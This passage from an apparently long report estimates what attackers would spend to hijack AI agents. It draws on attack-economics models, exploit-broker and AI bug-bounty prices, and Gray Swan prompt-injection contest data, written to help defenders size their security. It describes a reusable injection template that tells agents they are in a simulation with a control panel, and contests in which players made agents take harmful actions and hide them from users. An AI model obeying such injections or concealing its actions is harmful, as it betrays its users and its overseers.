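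Even a rich target may yield nothing. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking it is profitable, which means the attack works and the attacker can get the money out. If an attack costs *C* and a viable target yields a net gain of *G*, attacking everyone pays only when the share of viable targets exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of targets are viable, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

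An attacker who can't tell which targets are viable has to guess, and his wrong guesses use up the profit from his right ones. Herley considers an attacker who, given one viable and one non-viable target, picks the viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of targets are viable and the gain is nine times the cost, the most profitable strategy is to attack 82% of the viable targets. If only 1% are viable, that share falls to about 34%. When an attack is so expensive that even attacking the most promising 0.1% of the population loses money, he attacks roughly 0.2% of the viable targets.

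Viable targets are harder to identify when they are rare. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, he needs a feature that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among women who don't. Herley argues that scam emails from Nigerian princes are implausible because this solves the problem, since only the most gullible people reply and the scammer saves his effort for them.

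Stories about a clever break-in to one person's bank account usually leave out the cost of trying the same trick on everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the example of guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. This may work occasionally, but finding out the dogs' names of a million users would cost far more than the information is worth.

AI agents weaken some of this protection. Anyone can look up the balance of a wallet on a public blockchain, so an attacker can see the value before he spends anything. If many agents run on the same model and harness, he can also test his attack on his own copy and learn much more about his chances than he could from a victim's postcode or job title. He still has to find out which agents have spending caps or a person who approves payments. Herley suggests adding decoys to make the search harder, such as fake bank accounts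 that waste an attacker's time. Decoy agents with convincing balances could do the same, although on a public blockchain the balances would have to be real money.

Being an unattractive target gives no protection against scalable attacks. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2016) consider a thief who uses one flaw in widely installed software against every organisation that runs it. They conclude that organisations can protect themselves better by helping to protect each other. For agents, this could mean reporting a prompt injection promptly, so that the vendor can block it before the attacker profits from it elsewhere.

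### Must security spending grow with the stake?

The cost of securing Bitcoin has to rise in step with the value being protected. Bitcoin has no central operator. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions to the shared record, and the winner earns a reward. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) uses three steps to derive the cost of preventing this.

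Miners join as long as mining is profitable, so their total running cost rises until it equals the reward. If *N* units of computing power each cost *m* to run for the time it takes to add a block, and the reward per block is *R*, then:

*Nm* = *R*

An attacker has to run somewhat more power than the honest miners, say *A* times as much, for the duration of the attack, *t* blocks. The network is safe only if this costs him more than he would gain:

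*A* × *Nm* × *t* > *V*

Replacing *Nm* with *R* gives:

*R* > *V*/(*A* × *t*)

The network therefore has to pay rewards on every block in proportion to what an attacker could gain, even if nobody ever attacks. If the potential gain grows 1,000-fold, the rewards have to grow 1,000-fold too. Budish compares this to protecting a bank with only guards at the door. Ordinary banks also rely on police, who can cover many branches, and on prisons, which deter many robberies. The cost of police and prisons grows much more slowly than the money in the vaults.

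Part of this applies directly to agents. Without a risk of punishment, an agent is safe from a rational thief only if *c*/*q* is at least *V*, so if *V* grows 1,000 times larger, *c*/*q* must too. An owner who raises only *c* has the same problem as Bitcoin. If 1% of an attacker's messages succeed in hijacking an agent from which 1 million dollars can be extracted, the owner would have to charge 10,000 dollars a message, and honest customers would have to pay it too.

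A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest users than a fee. If the owner keeps the deposit whenever a monitor catches an attack, and the monitor catches half of the failed attacks, a deposit of about 20,000 dollars deters as well as the 10,000-dollar fee. Budish finds a similar effect for blockchains. If attackers stood to lose their equipment or coins as well as the running cost of the attack, security would be cheaper by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But taking an attacker's property requires either a legal system or software that can reliably tell attackers from honest users. Deposits for agents have the same weakness, since false alarms would cost innocent customers their money.

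The comparison does not hold when the owner lowers *q* instead. Bitcoin's miners and its attackers buy the same resource at the same price, and the protection lasts only as long as the miners keep paying. A developer, by contrast, trains a model once and can spread the cost over millions of agents. Budish notes that cryptography is also an exception to the proportional rule, because breaking a good code costs far more than using it. Nobody has shown that the same is true of defending language models. A cryptographer can choose a longer key and calculate how much extra work it creates for an attacker, but a developer has no comparable setting for *q*. Making *q* ten times smaller may cost a little or be impossible with current methods.

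However, a shared model is also a more valuable target. The training cost per agent falls as the fleet grows, but the developer has to protect the value of the entire fleet, because one injection may work on every agent in it.

### Attackers who accept losses

A state that wants to disrupt a payment system doesn't need to make a profit. Nagaraj and Lee model attackers who differ in how much they value harm and how much they fear retaliation. Each attacker chooses the action that maximises the value they place on the harm minus the cost of the attack and the expected punishment. A thief worries a good deal about being caught, while a hostile state may barely notice the cost.

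An attacker may have to choose between attacking a single firm and attacking the model that many firms' agents share. Suppose attacking the shared model costs 1 million dollars, brings in 500 dollars per agent, and carries an expected punishment equivalent to losing 2 million dollars. Attacking one firm costs 10,000 dollars, brings in 100,000 dollars, and carries almost no risk of punishment. A thief prefers to attack the shared model only if more than 6,180 agents use it. An attacker who doesn't fear punishment and values each dollar of harm at 10 dollars prefers it if more than 398 agents do.

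Nagaraj and Lee also propose a general formula for the cost of an attack. The attacker pays to shift the distribution of harm the agent would cause if nobody attacked it towards worse outcomes. The cost is proportional to the relative entropy, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the old distribution and the new one. A larger budget, as they use the term, means a lower price per unit of relative entropy. The attacker does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with the harm it does.

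In the simplest case, the agent loses either *V* or nothing. Consider an example in which it would lose *V* by accident 0.1% of the time, each unit of relative entropy costs the attacker 5,000 dollars, and the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. If *V* is 5,000 dollars, he spends about 5 dollars and barely changes the odds. If *V* is 50,000 dollars, he spends about 32,100 dollars and raises the probability of a loss to 96%. If *V* is 500,000 dollars, he spends about 34,500 dollars and succeeds almost every time. He never spends more than about 34,500 dollars, however large *V* is, because that is enough to make the loss certain.

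The main attraction of this formula is that it connects attackers to a method financial risk managers already use for worst-case planning. Nagaraj and Lee show that, under this cost, the worst case a cautious defender should plan for is exactly what the attacker would choose. They don't show that real attacks cost what the formula implies, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. Elsewhere in the chapter, they use a cost that rises with the square of the probability of attack. Under that assumption, a tenfold larger prize justifies a hundredfold increase in spending until success is certain. The formula is better suited to designing a stress test than to predicting an attacker's budget in dollars.

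Their treatment of different attackers is more useful in practice because it explains why past incidents can mislead. Most recorded attacks come from people who want money and prefer easy targets. But if a state causes a disaster in one year out of a hundred, the worst 1% of years will be those with a state attack, however many thefts occur in the others. A record of small thefts is therefore a poor guide to how hard a state would try.

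### Matching the model to the deployment

The table shows what each model predicts for the same hard-to-trick agent, with *k* (or *c*/*q*) set to 5,000 dollars. The contest prediction leaves out the agent's resistance, which hardly changes the total at these values.

| Model | Spending when *V* is 50,000 dollars | Spending when *V* is 500,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with immediate results | 5,000 | 5,000 |
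| Payment in advance, exponential curve | 11,500 | 23,000 |
| Payment in advance, slower curve | 10,800 | 45,000 |
| Relative-entropy cost, 0.1% accident rate | 32,100 | 34,500 |
| Ten competing attackers, in total | 45,000 | 450,000 |

Repeated attempts are the natural model for a refund agent, or any other agent that strangers can talk to freely, because the attacker sees each reply and can adjust. The owner needs to know *c*/*q* and whether a failed attempt has any consequence for the attacker worse than having to open a new account. If *V* is well above the break-even stake, the owner should expect someone to keep trying until they succeed, and the low spending in the first row is a bad sign for the owner.

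An agent that reads email or web pages fits the payment-in-advance models better, especially if the attacker can't see what it does with them. The attacker has to decide how many pages to plant or how long to rehearse before learning anything. For a large stake, the slower curve is the safer assumption until someone measures the real one. If the attacker gets feedback, such as seeing the agent open a page or receiving a reply to a message, the case is closer to repeated attempts.

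The contest model suits a well-known agent whose balance is public and whose money goes to whoever steals it first. The clearest example is a famous chatbot that runs a public cryptocurrency wallet. A company's internal payment agent also controls money, but it has far fewer potential attackers because few people know how it works or can reach it. Those who can are often employees with a lot to lose, so the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty matter most.

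For a consumer agent with a small balance, the attacker's budget depends on the total he can collect from everyone who uses the same product, which the vendor can estimate better than any single user. For agents that banks or power companies depend on, the owner should also plan for an attacker who doesn't need to recover what he spends, such as a hostile state. In that case it makes more sense to estimate how many skilled people the state could assign to the attack, and for how long, than to start from *V*.

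## Pricing a working attack from exploit markets and bug bounties

All of these models require an estimate of what it costs to trick the agent, and the 5,000 dollars used so far was invented. Market prices may provide a real estimate. Specialists have sold working attacks on phones, browsers and office software for about two decades, and AI vendors now pay for reports of flaws in their agents. If an attack sells for 100,000 dollars, it probably cost the seller less than that to make, and the buyer probably expects to gain more than that from it.

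The cost of an attack to its seller includes his failed attempts. Suppose a month of work costs a specialist $20,000 and one month in ten produces an attack he can sell. He spends $200,000 per success on average, so he'll eventually leave the business if attacks sell for $150,000. This is *c*/*q* again, with a month of work as the attempt. If specialists can enter and leave the market freely, the price should settle near that average, plus a premium for the rarest skills.

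The buyer can reuse the attack, so its price corresponds to *D*, the development cost in the formula for mass attacks. The buyer still has to pay for each use.

### What a broker's money buys

The most expensive attacks exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Brokers buy these from researchers, develop them into finished products and resell them to intelligence and military agencies, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. Zerodium, a broker founded in 2015, charged its customers at least $500,000 a year, according to *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Qamar, 2015). Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, sells to Western and allied governments, while Russia's Operation Zero sells only to buyers outside NATO.

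Zerodium paid its list prices only for exclusive, previously unreported flaws, which the seller could not offer to anyone else or report to the maker. Exclusivity matters because each additional user makes it more likely that somebody notices the attack and the maker fixes the flaw. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a list of about 150 prices compiled by AI agents, includes a 2024 forum listing in which the seller of an attack on Fortinet's VPN software asked about 60,000 dollars for exclusive rights and 30,000 for a copy. At those prices, a seller who expects three customers earns more from copies, so the price of one copy can be well below what the attack cost to develop. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, paid a Russian developer between 39,000 and 45,000 dollars for each of three attacks on Adobe Flash, which he remained free to sell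 to others.

Reliability also raises the price. A buyer with one chance at a target worth 1 million dollars should pay at most 250,000 for an attack that works a quarter of the time, but up to 900,000 for one that works nine times in ten. When the security researcher Charlie Miller offered a Linux attack to US government agencies, one offered him 10,000 dollars. Another later offered 80,000 if the attack worked on a particular version of Linux, and he settled for 50,000 without that condition.

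Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that most disputes about prices come from mixing up different goods. A flaw, a tested way of exploiting it, a complete chain of exploits that takes over a device, and the access the customer ultimately wants all have different prices. A complete chain also needs upkeep, because any software update can break it. In Ellis's example, a $7 million chain might need $200,000 of work a month, or $2.4 million a year.

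Brokers make sellers share the risk that an attack will soon stop working. Maor Shwartz, a former broker quoted by Ellis, paid a first instalment once his firm had tested the attack and the rest over three to six months. He took a commission of 15 to 17%. An attack on an AI agent would probably sell at a further discount, because the developer could block it early by changing the model or a filter for every customer at once.

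### Offers for phone attacks

In 2016, Zerodium raised its regular maximum for an iPhone attack from $500,000 to $1.5 million (Reisinger, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*, 2016). By 2019 it was offering $2 million for an attack that needs no action by the phone's owner (Schneier on Security, *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*). Crowdfense raised its offer from $3 million in 2019 to between $5 million and $7 million in 2024 (9to5Mac), and its list had the same maximum in May 2026 (ForkLog).

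Two offers are far above the rest. In 2023, Operation Zero offered $20 million for complete iPhone or Android attacks (SecurityWeek, *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*). Advanced Security Solutions, a new firm in the Emirates, offered the same amount for a way to hack any smartphone by text message (Red Hot Cyber, *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions*, 2025).

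| Year | Broker | Posted maximum for an iPhone attack, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | 500,000 (1 million in a temporary promotion) |
| 2016 | Zerodium | 1.5 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | 2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | 3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | 20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | 7 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | 20 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | 7 million |

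Leaving out the temporary promotion and the two 20-million offers, the maximum rose fourteenfold between 2015 and 2024, or about 34% a year.

### Offers are not sales

A firm can advertise a payout at no cost, even if it doesn't have the money. In July 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported on IRIS C2, a Virginia firm that advertises payouts from $10,000 to $7 million. According to Krebs, Jacob Wohl runs it with Jack Burkman, though Wohl says Burkman has no part in its daily business. Both men have pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud, and their earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies. IRIS C2's top offer equals Crowdfense's, but it isn't evidence that a phone attack costs $7 million to make or that the firm has $7 million.

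Even a serious broker's top price may be for an attack that nobody can supply. CPO Magazine notes that Operation Zero offered "up to" $20 million, with a floor of $200,000. Cyber Security News reports that its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said the offers might be temporary. *Confirmed Historical Prices* says he had cut the $20 million figure to $2.5 million by August 2025.

Forum listings have the opposite bias, since they show what sellers hope to get. A listing for an attack on Apple's iOS 26, also covered by Cyber Security News, had no confirmed buyer, and nobody had verified that the attack worked. Ordinary criminals deal in much smaller sums. Trend Micro found that buyers on underground forums typically offered about $2,000 for attacks on known flaws and over $10,000 for zero-days.

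Confirmed sales are rare. *Confirmed Historical Prices* includes an iPhone attack that a US government contractor bought for $250,000 in 2012, and the $900,000 that the FBI paid Azimuth Security in 2016 to get into a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI paid more than the broker Zerodium's standing offer of $500,000 at the time, although Azimuth's attack was for a phone the FBI already had. A broker's price list shows what the broker will pay a researcher, and the final customer may pay more.

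Hacking Team's leaked emails show that it bargained one Windows attack down from 150,000 dollars to 95,000 and one Adobe Reader attack from 100,000 to 80,500, paying 63% and 81% of the asking prices. The same compilation estimates that brokers pay 30 to 70% of their posted maximums. By that estimate, Crowdfense would pay 2.1 to 4.9 million dollars where its posted maximum is 7 million.

The compilation's most striking comparison is much less reliable. Peter Williams stole eight exploits from a US defence contractor and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each. The $20 million offer is more than 120 times that average, a gap the compilation calls the most important number in the market. But the offer was for a complete phone attack, and the eight exploits may have been parts of attacks or aimed at other software. A thief also has no development costs to recover,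 so he can accept less than the exploits cost to develop.

### Harder targets or keener buyers

Offers may have risen fourteenfold because phones became much harder to attack, or because governments wanted the attacks more. In the second case, the cost of making an attack may hardly have changed. If prices for attacks on AI agents rise because of demand, the increase is not evidence that the agents are more secure.

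The number of attacks sold would help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a broker buys ten attacks a year at 500,000 dollars each, then doubles its price. If it gets only five the next year, attacks have become harder to produce. If it gets fifteen, higher demand has probably drawn more specialists into the work. Brokers publish their prices but not their purchases, so outsiders can't run this test. Records of how many hours specialists spend on each working attack would be even better evidence.

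Comparing two products that the same customers buy avoids part of the problem. In 2016 Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said sophisticated iPhone attacks were about 7.5 times harder than Android ones. Zerodium offered $1.5 million for an iPhone attack and $200,000 for an Android one. Because the ratio of these prices is also exactly 7.5, he may have set the prices by difficulty or inferred the difficulty from the prices.

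Android exploits overtook iPhone exploits on Zerodium's price list in 2019, at 2.5 million dollars against 2 million. Zerodium credited security work by Google and Samsung, according to Security Affairs' *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*. *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), from the EU's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, gives the same explanation, but only as a possibility. A general rise in government demand would have lifted both prices, so the reversal is better evidence than either price alone that Android had become harder to attack. It isn't conclusive, since customers may also have become more interested in Android users.

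Sudden jumps in exploit prices suggest that demand has risen. Phones didn't become many times harder to attack in the week that Operation Zero announced its 20 million dollar offer, and the firm cited "high demand on the market". 9to5Mac adds that the war in Ukraine and sanctions may have inflated Russian prices by discouraging researchers from dealing with a Russian buyer. That would raise the price for Russian buyers without making phones more secure.

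Faster security updates could raise or lower the price of a working attack. They make the attack more expensive to maintain, but also less valuable because it expires sooner. Better tools for finding flaws can lower the price even if the target stays the same. Research publicised in HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concluded that price alone doesn't control the market.

### What vendors pay for flaws in AI products

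A vendor's bounty is usually easier to interpret than a broker's offer, because the rules state what the finder has to demonstrate. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for text that hijacks another person's agent, including OpenAI's browser agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. The attack has to work at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports that the maximum reward is $7,500, for high-severity, consistently reproducible problems with clear suggestions for fixing them.

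Jailbreaks fall outside that programme, but OpenAI pays for some of them elsewhere. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biological safety tests. Only researchers it has accepted can take part, and they must sign a confidentiality agreement.

The new reward applied to both GPT-5.6 and the older GPT-5.5, which is unlikely to have become twice as hard to jailbreak when the reward doubled. OpenAI may have valued the reports more, or found that 25,000 dollars attracted too few good ones. Similarly, the gap between 50,000 dollars for a biological jailbreak and 7,500 dollars for hijacking an agent does not show that the jailbreak takes about seven times as much work.

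Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in 2025, excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks themselves, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It pays for some of their consequences. OODA Loop's examples are a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The top reward is 20,000 dollars for harmful actions by a major product, or 30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty. An automated summary on Particle News puts the maximum at 15,000 dollars for stealing sensitive data and 5,000 for manipulating an assistant's context. By the programme's launch, Google had paid more than 430,000 dollars for flaws in its AI products. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic and Microsoft have also opened bounty programmes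 in recent years.

### Why a small reward can compete with a crime

Someone who finds a way to hijack an agent can be better off reporting the flaw, even if the agent controls far more than 7,500 dollars. The thief in the earlier 100,000-dollar example could expect to keep 8,160 dollars. If he also ran a 5% risk of a prison term that he would pay 100,000 dollars to avoid, the theft would be worth only 3,160 dollars to him, which is less than a 4,000-dollar bounty.

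Someone who finds a flaw may not know how to launder money, and doesn't need to build a finished attack to claim a bounty. Waiting to report the flaw is risky because only the first person to report it gets paid. In 2022, Google paid a record $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws, according to ForkLog. That is about a quarter of Zerodium's highest public offer for an Android attack, although the chain may not have met Zerodium's conditions.

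Many bounty hunters aren't mainly after money. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, report that most hunters on HackerOne work part-time, 27% are full-time students, and the median payment is $800. Some want experience, a reputation or a job. A low reward that still attracts reports therefore doesn't prove that the flaws were easy to find, because money was only part of what the hunters gained.

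This no longer holds when one flaw exposes many victims. If the attack in the example works on 1,000 similar agents before the vendor stops it, the thief could collect about 8 million dollars. All the rewards in OpenAI's and Google's tables are far smaller, so the vendor has to rely on the finder's honesty or fear of arrest.

Sridhar and Ng found a hint that the value of flaws to criminals draws some hunters away from bug bounties. Companies in finance received 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside finance, retail, healthcare and government, when the median programme received four. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had suggested that hunters report fewer flaws in banks because criminals can easily turn those flaws into money, but banks may instead have fewer flaws to find. The difference is significant at the 1% level in the paper's main table, but not even at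 the 5% level according to its abstract.

### How hunters respond to higher rewards

Rewards help predict attackers' behaviour if they show how much extra work a larger reward attracts. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 10% increase in rewards raises the number of flaws supplied by 2%.

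Sridhar and Ng estimated the elasticity of bug reports with respect to bounties from monthly records of HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020, with more than 50,000 valid reports. They related each programme's number of reports to its bounty, age, industry and speed in fixing flaws. In their preferred estimate, doubling the bounty adds about 0.55 reports a month. For a programme that receives four reports a month, that is an elasticity of about 0.2. Their overall range is 0.1 to 0.2.

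The researchers think their estimate is probably too low because they couldn't measure how serious the flaws were. Companies whose remaining flaws are hard to find may also pay more and receive fewer reports, which would hide part of the bounty's effect. The study corrected statistically for the number of new programmes and the speed of fixes, but not for the bounty itself. HackerOne's programme managers told the researchers that beginners care little about the size of the bounty, while the best hunters respond to it more.

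Google's rewards provide a stronger test. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, called Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, but left the maximums for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after, using 957 flaws reported by 487 people. They also tracked two Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed.

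Total reports rose 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month, while the average payment rose 177%. That gives an elasticity of 0.21, very close to the HackerOne estimate. The elasticity for high-severity flaws was about as low. But reports of Tier 0 flaws rose from one every three months to more than three a month, while their average payment rose 124%, which gives an elasticity of 7.24. The elasticity for reports of exceptional quality was also above 1.

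The Tier 0 result comes from about six flaws before the change and twenty after it, so its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 32.4. Percentage changes also exaggerate the elasticity when quantities grow this much. Using logarithms gives about 2.9 for Tier 0 and 0.3 for all flaws. Even 2.9 can't hold for large increases in the reward, since it implies that a tenfold increase would bring roughly 700 times as many Tier 0 flaws.

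Average payments are also a noisy measure of the incentive because they depend on which flaws people find. They rose 76% even in the two programmes that hadn't changed their reward tables. The comparison is still useful because reports to those programmes rose only 11%.

People who had taken part before produced much of the increase in valuable flaws reported to Google. The company didn't attract many newcomers, but a few very productive ones supplied much of the rest. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who earn much of their income from this work, from people who come across a flaw while using a product. A higher reward gives professionals a reason to choose harder targets but makes little difference to accidental finders.

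The Tier 0 result is more worrying for an agent's owner, because the work of the few attackers who could succeed can rise sharply even when the total number of attackers rises only slightly. Some of Google's gain probably came from other companies' programmes, since no major competitor raised its rewards at the time. Similarly, specialist attackers can switch to an agent whose balance grows tenfold while others stay the same, but if every agent's balance grows, there may be too few specialists to target them all.

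Both studies count flaws found, not effort spent. If finding twice as many flaws takes four times the work, an elasticity of 0.2 in flaws means 0.4 in effort. Most newcomers to Google's programme never found a valid flaw, and these figures leave out their hours. Public prize contests can also record failed attempts.

The elasticities also help interpret broker prices. Suppose the price of an attack doubles and the number sold falls by half. With an elasticity of 0.2 and no change in difficulty, sales should have risen by about 15%. Supply at any given price has therefore fallen by about 56%, which suggests a harder target or a shortage of specialists. With an elasticity of 1, the fall would be 75%.

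### Rewards tied to the funds at risk

Cryptocurrency projects come closest to paying bounties in proportion to the value at risk. Immunefi, a bounty platform for such projects, promotes a convention of paying 10% of the funds at risk for a critical flaw, usually up to a cap. A flaw that exposes $100 million would earn its finder $10 million unless the cap applies. By comparison, the Grok attacker returned all but 12 to 20% of the funds taken.

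Whether a bounty of 10% of the funds at risk is enough depends on how likely a thief is to get caught. Suppose he could keep 70% of the stolen funds after selling and laundering them, but if caught would lose all of it and face a punishment he considers as bad as losing $2 million. With $1 million at risk, reporting the flaw pays better if his chance of getting caught is above 22%. With $100 million at risk, that chance must be above 83%, because the bounty and the stolen funds both grow with the amount at risk while the punishment stays the same.

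Rewards under the 10% rule don't reflect how hard a flaw was to find. A reward of 10 million dollars may go to someone who spent an afternoon on it. But the rule can help researchers separate the effect of a larger prize from that of a harder target, which broker lists can't do. When a rise in the price of a coin doubles the value of a project's deposits, the uncapped reward doubles too, while the code stays the same. Any resulting change in reports would come from the larger prize.

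HackenProof, a bounty company with an interest in the answer, argues in *1,100+ Valid Critical Vulnerabilities Later* that a report costs a fraction of a live attack. If the bounty is 10% of the loss from an attack, this is true of any flaw that a thief would otherwise have used. But the project also pays for flaws that no thief would have found, so it saves less than the tenfold difference suggests.

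Applying the convention to AI agents would raise their bug bounties a lot. If one injection could take 500 dollars from each of 10,000 agents, the funds at risk would be 5 million dollars and the bounty would be 500,000 dollars, about 17 times Google's maximum. The calculation is straightforward for agents that control wallets, but for an agent that reads email or edits code, somebody would first have to estimate how much the access is worth.

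### Is there a market price for hijacking an agent?

Prompt injections and jailbreaks have no credible market price. *Confirmed Historical Prices* covers sales and offers for offensive use from 2007 to 2026 and includes neither. Most deals in this market stay secret, so private sales may exist, but nobody can estimate a price from them. OpenAI and Google do pay rewards, but each vendor sets the amounts alone, for its own product and under its own rules.

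Injections may also be hard to sell through brokers. A buyer can copy the text after seeing it work once, the seller can't easily guarantee that nobody else will find a similar wording, and the developer may retrain the model before the last instalment is due. A capable attacker may prefer to write his own. The lack of a market is therefore weak evidence of what an injection costs, because injections could be too hard to produce reliably or too easy to be worth buying.

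Prices for other ways of getting the same access are more reliable. The Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged government clients between 10,000 and 75,000 dollars per compromised email account, according to Ellis. Such prices limit what a client would pay for an injection that gets the same mail, but they don't show how much the injection would cost to make, which might be 100 dollars or 1 million.

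Vendor rewards can serve as trial values for *D* until better data exist. If an attack works half the time, as OpenAI's rules require, it recovers its development cost when *V* exceeds *D*/(0.5*N*), where *N* is the number of agents the attack reaches. The table leaves out the cost of delivering the attack. For comparison, it includes a much higher value of *D*, typical of offers for phone attacks.

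| Assumed development cost, in dollars | *V* needed with one target | *V* needed per agent with 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 (OpenAI's maximum for a hijacked agent) | 15,000 | 150 |
| 50,000 (OpenAI's reward for a biological jailbreak) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 million (Zerodium's 2019 offer for an iPhone attack) | 4 million | 40,000 |

The first row is the cautious choice for an ordinary agent, and even that figure may be too high. If bounty hunters regularly collect 7,500 dollars for attacks like this, some of them can probably produce one for less. An unclaimed reward would justify a higher figure only if capable people had tried to win it, and a reward table doesn't show how many tried.

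## How much effort prizes have drawn in public contests

In a public contest, the organiser offers money to anyone who hijacks an agent. The organiser also logs every attempt, including failures. Contests are the closest thing to an experiment on how reward affects effort, though organisers have changed many other conditions along with the prize.

### The two Gray Swan competitions

The security firm Gray Swan ran the largest such contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with Britain's AI Security Institute as main sponsor. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 anonymised models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, players had to get a medical clerk's AI assistant to disclose another patient's records. Players either chatted with the agent or planted instructions in material it would read, and saw the result at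 once. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan contest, which lasted three weeks and allowed only indirect injections. NIST's AI standards centre wrote about the same contest. In most settings, players had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide it from its user. In other ways, their task was easier than a real attacker's, because they could read the whole conversation up to the injection, they knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their extra filters.

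| | Spring 2025 | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money, in dollars | 171,800 | 40,000 |
| People | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per attempt | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| Prize money per success, in dollars | 2.80 | 4.60 |

### Why an attempt cost more than ten cents

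These averages measure what the organisers paid rather than how much effort the players made. With a fixed prize pool, twice as many attempts would have halved the prize money per attempt without reducing the effort each one took. Only 161 people won cash in the spring contest, according to Gray Swan (2025), so the other players were unpaid. Some of the prize money was for other tasks, such as finding harmless requests that the models wrongly refused. The ten best players also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, which some may have valued more than the cash.

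Players spent mostly time rather than money. If an attempt took two minutes on average, they spent 60,000 hours on the spring contest. At 10 dollars an hour, that time was worth 600,000 dollars, while the prizes totaled 171,800 dollars. In the basic Tullock contest, total spending never exceeds the prize, so under these assumptions the players must have wanted something besides the money. At that wage, their time would be worth no more than the prizes only if the average attempt took at most 34 seconds. Players could work that fast by pasting the same text into one setting after another, but not by writing a new attack each time.

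A success took 29 attempts on average in the spring contest and 31 in the later one. If a specialist costs 100 dollars an hour and needs two minutes per attempt, a success costs about 100 dollars in labour, far more than the 2.80 or 4.60 dollars in prize money. A real attacker may also have to pay for accounts and for getting the text in front of the agent, and risks arrest.

The average also mixes new discoveries with copies. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked in 21 settings and on nine models with only small changes. It tells the agent that it is inside a simulation with a control panel. Finding such a template may take days, while each further use takes seconds. In the earlier formulas, finding the template is the development cost *D* and reusing it is part of the attempt cost *c*, so 4.60 dollars is a poor estimate of either.

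An attack also counted if it succeeded only once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. That is roughly the reliability OpenAI's bug bounty requires, but someone with only one chance at a valuable wallet would want a more reliable attack.

### Persistent players and steady returns

In the indirect-injection contest, the top 50 players made about 88% of the attempts, an average of some 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. They also had about 88% of the successes, which suggests they won more mainly because they tried more. However, the 50 most active players may not have been exactly the 50 most successful, so the figures can't fully separate persistence from skill.

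The spring contest spread its prize money more evenly, but the ten best players still won about 53,700 dollars, or 31% of the total. Five of them each broke 924 different combinations of model and setting. There were 21 models and 44 settings, which makes 924 combinations, so these five had probably broken everything available to them. A larger prize could hardly have drawn more breaks from them. For the owner of an agent, the total number of attackers may matter less than whether one of a few dozen persistent people decides to attack it.

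For every model in the indirect-injection contest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Bug bounty data don't show whether finding twice as many flaws takes more than twice the work, but in this contest, twice as many successes took about twice as many attempts. Some models' success rates rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because players had found a good strategy and kept reusing it.

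Successes are more likely to follow a straight line in a contest than in real life, because the organisers added new settings in waves and counted a reworded copy of an old attack as a new success. If a vendor blocked each attack after its first success, attackers would probably get fewer successes for the same effort. The line also combines successes against many targets, so it doesn't show the chance of breaking into one particular agent.

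The logs also show that the hardest models did not draw proportionally more attempts than the easiest. In the spring contest, the hardest model to attack was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, where 1.47% of attempts succeeded, and the easiest was Llama 3.3 70B, at 6.49%. If equal numbers of players had attacked both until they succeeded, the Claude model would have received 4.4 times as many attempts. It received 1.4 times as many, about 110,000 against 76,000. In the later contest, the hardest model, Claude Opus 4.5, received fewer attempts than the easiest, Gemini 2.5 Pro (12,000 against 19,600).

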